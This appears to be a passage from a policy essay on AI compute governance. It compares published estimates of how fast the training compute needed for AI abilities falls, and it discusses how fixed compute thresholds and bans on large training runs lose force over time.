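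That objection is strong against rules for AI in general but much weaker against rules for clusters of 10,000 specialised chips, which affect very few people. It would be stronger if ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Regulating applications also means waiting until a model exists. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and that nobody can easily prove that every copy has been deleted. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

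### How fast compute requirements fall

Both sides need to know how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls slowly, governments have years to act before a dangerous ability takes little compute to train, but if it falls fast, a threshold may be out of date before a treaty takes effect.

Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold.

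Epoch AI estimates about sixfold algorithmic progress a year from a statistical analysis of frontier models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess across all stages of training is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold from models released between 2023 and 2025. Its overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

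They disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI measures how little compute anyone needs to match an ability that already exists, which is easier for developers who are catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that they can copy the leaders' methods or train on text written by a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early model trained in this way, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model.

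The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares pairs of models and finds gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

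Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that improvements over about a decade made training some 3,000 times more efficient at the compute frontier of 2023, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP. If so, small projects benefit much less than the headline rates suggest. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP would allow runs up to a million times larger.

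The cost of using a model falls faster than the compute needed to train one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for different tests, compared with an estimate that the compute needed for training halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

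Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts for both and finds a remaining fall of about threefold a year. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute for each use tenfold. Prices can therefore fall while training runs grow, so the 13-fold figure should not be used to predict how quickly a training threshold will become outdated.

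### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a result that takes *C* FLOP today will take

*C* / *a*^*t*

after *t* years. At sixfold a year, what takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The table shows how long it would take for three results to come within reach at different rates. The 16 H100s in the middle column are the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

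| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today's 10^25 FLOP result needs only 10^24 | 16 H100s can match that result in a year | A model like GPT-6 Astra needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 8.3 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 1.7 years | 3 years |
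| 20-fold (MIRI) | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

Faster progress also shortens the run in the first worked case. With sixfold progress a year, the barred customer could, after one year, train the same model in five days instead of 29. The provider's 18-day cut-off would come too late after a little over three months. Checking customers before they start would still work if the check also covered smaller rentals.

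The rates may not stay constant under a ban. Epoch AI notes that learning from a stronger model reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability but cannot take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from. If nobody could train above the threshold, this source of progress would eventually run out. It would still help people match models that existed before the ban, including GPT-6 Astra if they could use its answers. A ban on large runs would also stop researchers from testing new methods at scale.

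A rule that only imposes duties ages differently, because more and more developers cross a threshold like the EU's 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, and chips do 49% more work per dollar each year. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That makes sense if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. But keeping an ability out of reach requires lowering the threshold as methods improve, so raising it would make the rule less effective for that purpose.

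### Positions in between

Kryś and colleagues accept much of the argument that controls on compute are eroding. They think scattered training will make runs harder to find and shut down, and that checks on customers are advancing too slowly. But they also expect compute to remain important, because low-communication methods let developers spread their chips across more places without reducing the number they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and will still have far more chips. Export controls should therefore continue to slow whole countries down.

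Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will match the frontier this decade, but expects them not to trail far behind. It concludes that they limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres. Such rules can't cover models that decentralised projects are able to train, and the scale of training they can manage rises every year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the least compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has fallen rapidly. At the frontier, however, the share of performance explained by larger training runs rose from 77% to 88%. Withholding compute can therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for a long time, even though it only delays the rival's access to any particular ability.

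Barnett considers several ways a government that wants to prevent a particular AI ability could gain time. It could lower the threshold, monitor smaller clusters or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they could train. Each step would bring more people under the rules, and none would work if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require limits on some research. Those limits would be harder to enforce than limits on chips, because inspectors would have to interview researchers about their work, and some might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.
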